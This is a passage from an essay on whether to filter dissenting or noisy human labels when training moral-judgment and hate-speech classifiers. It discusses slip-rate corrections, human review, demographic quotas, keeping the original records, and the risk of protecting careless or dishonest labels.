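On a fixed budget, collecting several labels per item means labeling fewer items. A budget of 10,000 labels covers 10,000 stories with one label each or 1,000 stories with ten each. With few raters, the share who hold a view is also a crude estimate of its share in the population. If 4 percent of people hold a view, a group of three random raters will include none of them about 88 percent of the time. Most of the rest of the time it will include one, which makes the view look as if a third of people hold it. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, found that training on individual votes works better than training on their shares when photographs have only a few labels each, and that the two methods perform equally well when each photograph has many.

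The shares still include every slip. An engineer who knows the slip rate $e$ can correct the total without judging any individual label, using the earlier formula for the share of sincere dissenters, $(p-e)/(1-2e)$. If 8 percent of labels are dissenting and 5 percent of answers are slips, the corrected share is 3.3 percent. However, the slip rate has to be right for that kind of question. If the engineer assumes a 5 percent slip rate for a practice with only 4 percent dissenting labels, the correction removes the whole minority.

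### Review, quotas and records

A filter that finds suspicious labels can send them to a person instead of deleting them. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues propose something similar for a finished system. On the Gab posts, they measured how evenly the model's heads split, on a scale from 0 to 0.25. The average was 0.049 when the heads' combined vote matched the majority label and 0.170 when it did not, so a platform could send posts with high scores to human moderators.

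Reviewers make mistakes too. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), a study of how papers document their datasets, rechecked 100 human annotations that had already passed a quality check and found that 26 percent were wrong. People had often overlooked small details. On moral questions, a reviewer can also mistake disagreement for error. Asking reviewers whether the rater misread the text is safer than asking whether they agree with the label, although they may not be able to tell if the rater gave no explanation.

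Mokhberian and colleagues suggested limiting removals by demographic group, but did not test the idea. Suppose one group supplied 9,000 labels and another 1,000, and a filter flags 2 percent of the first group's labels and 10 percent of the second's, or 280 in all. Removing the same share from each group, 2.8 percent, would delete 252 labels from the larger group and 28 from the smaller one. The smaller group would keep 72 labels that the filter flagged, and the larger group would lose 72 that it did not. This helps if the smaller group's labels were flagged because of its views, but hurts if that group had received confusing instructions and made more mistakes. The quota also doesn't protect individuals with unusual views, because the filter will still pick the most unusual labels within each group.

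The easiest safeguard is to keep the original labels and record what the filter removed, the filter's version and settings, and how the rater's answer differed from the model's. The SCRUPLES collection has more than 600,000 votes, which would fit in a file well under 100 megabytes. Someone who later doubts the filter's decisions can then reverse them. The original labels will also show the growth of a minority view that is not visible in the cleaned data.

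Both Mokhberian and colleagues and Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues urge dataset builders to publish each annotator's labels, which most still don't do. The main risk is to privacy, because a long list of one person's judgments about hate speech can reveal a lot about their politics, even if only a number identifies them. Publishing the labels also doesn't help users of the current model, which has already learned from the cleaned ones.

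### The cost of protecting bad labels

Every method that protects dissent also protects some labels that nobody should want. Suppose that, in the original example, raters meant ten of the 40 "acceptable" labels on plainly cruel acts, and the other 30 were slips. Asking the raters again removes the slips and keeps the ten. A chatbot that gave each verdict as often as it appears in the remaining labels would tell about one in 37 users who asked about a plainly cruel act that it is acceptable.

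Dishonest raters can also exploit these protections. An insincere rater can confirm his answer as easily as a sincere one. In Belay and colleagues' method, each cluster's model gets one vote on the final answer, however few labels the cluster supplied. One of the three clusters for Nigerian Pidgin covered only 1,266 posts, compared with 9,736 and 8,208 for the others. Equal votes help a real minority, but they would also help a small group that agreed in advance to label every insult harmless.

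A defender of cleaning can add that these harms are more certain than the benefits. A bad label in a hate-speech filter's training data affects users as soon as a company deploys the filter, whereas deleting a dissenting label affects moral progress only if the dissenting view is right and people rely on the system enough for the deletion to matter. This argument is strong for removing labels that are very likely to be careless, but weaker for removing sincere ones, because keeping them doesn't always make a model more toxic. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot trained on all the ratings became less toxic than the one trained on the majority's.

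Keeping a label also doesn't commit a developer to acting on it. A dataset can record disagreement, but a moderation system must either block a post or allow it, so someone has to choose a rule. Belay and colleagues used a hate-speech collection, covering several African languages, whose builders counted a post as hate if it had two votes for "hate" and two for another label. That rule makes sense if missing a hateful post is worse than wrongly flagging a harmless one, but a company that mainly feared censorship could reasonably choose the opposite.

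The developer must also decide whose dissent counts. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite research showing that feminist and anti-racist activists consistently label hate speech differently from ordinary crowd workers. They propose that a platform could keep one model and adjust its predictions to different value systems, for instance in different countries. This keeps everyone's labels, but the platform must still decide which values to apply to a user in a country where people disagree. A developer might reasonably ignore ten people's approval of cruelty when building a chatbot for children and still keep their labels in data for studying public opinion.
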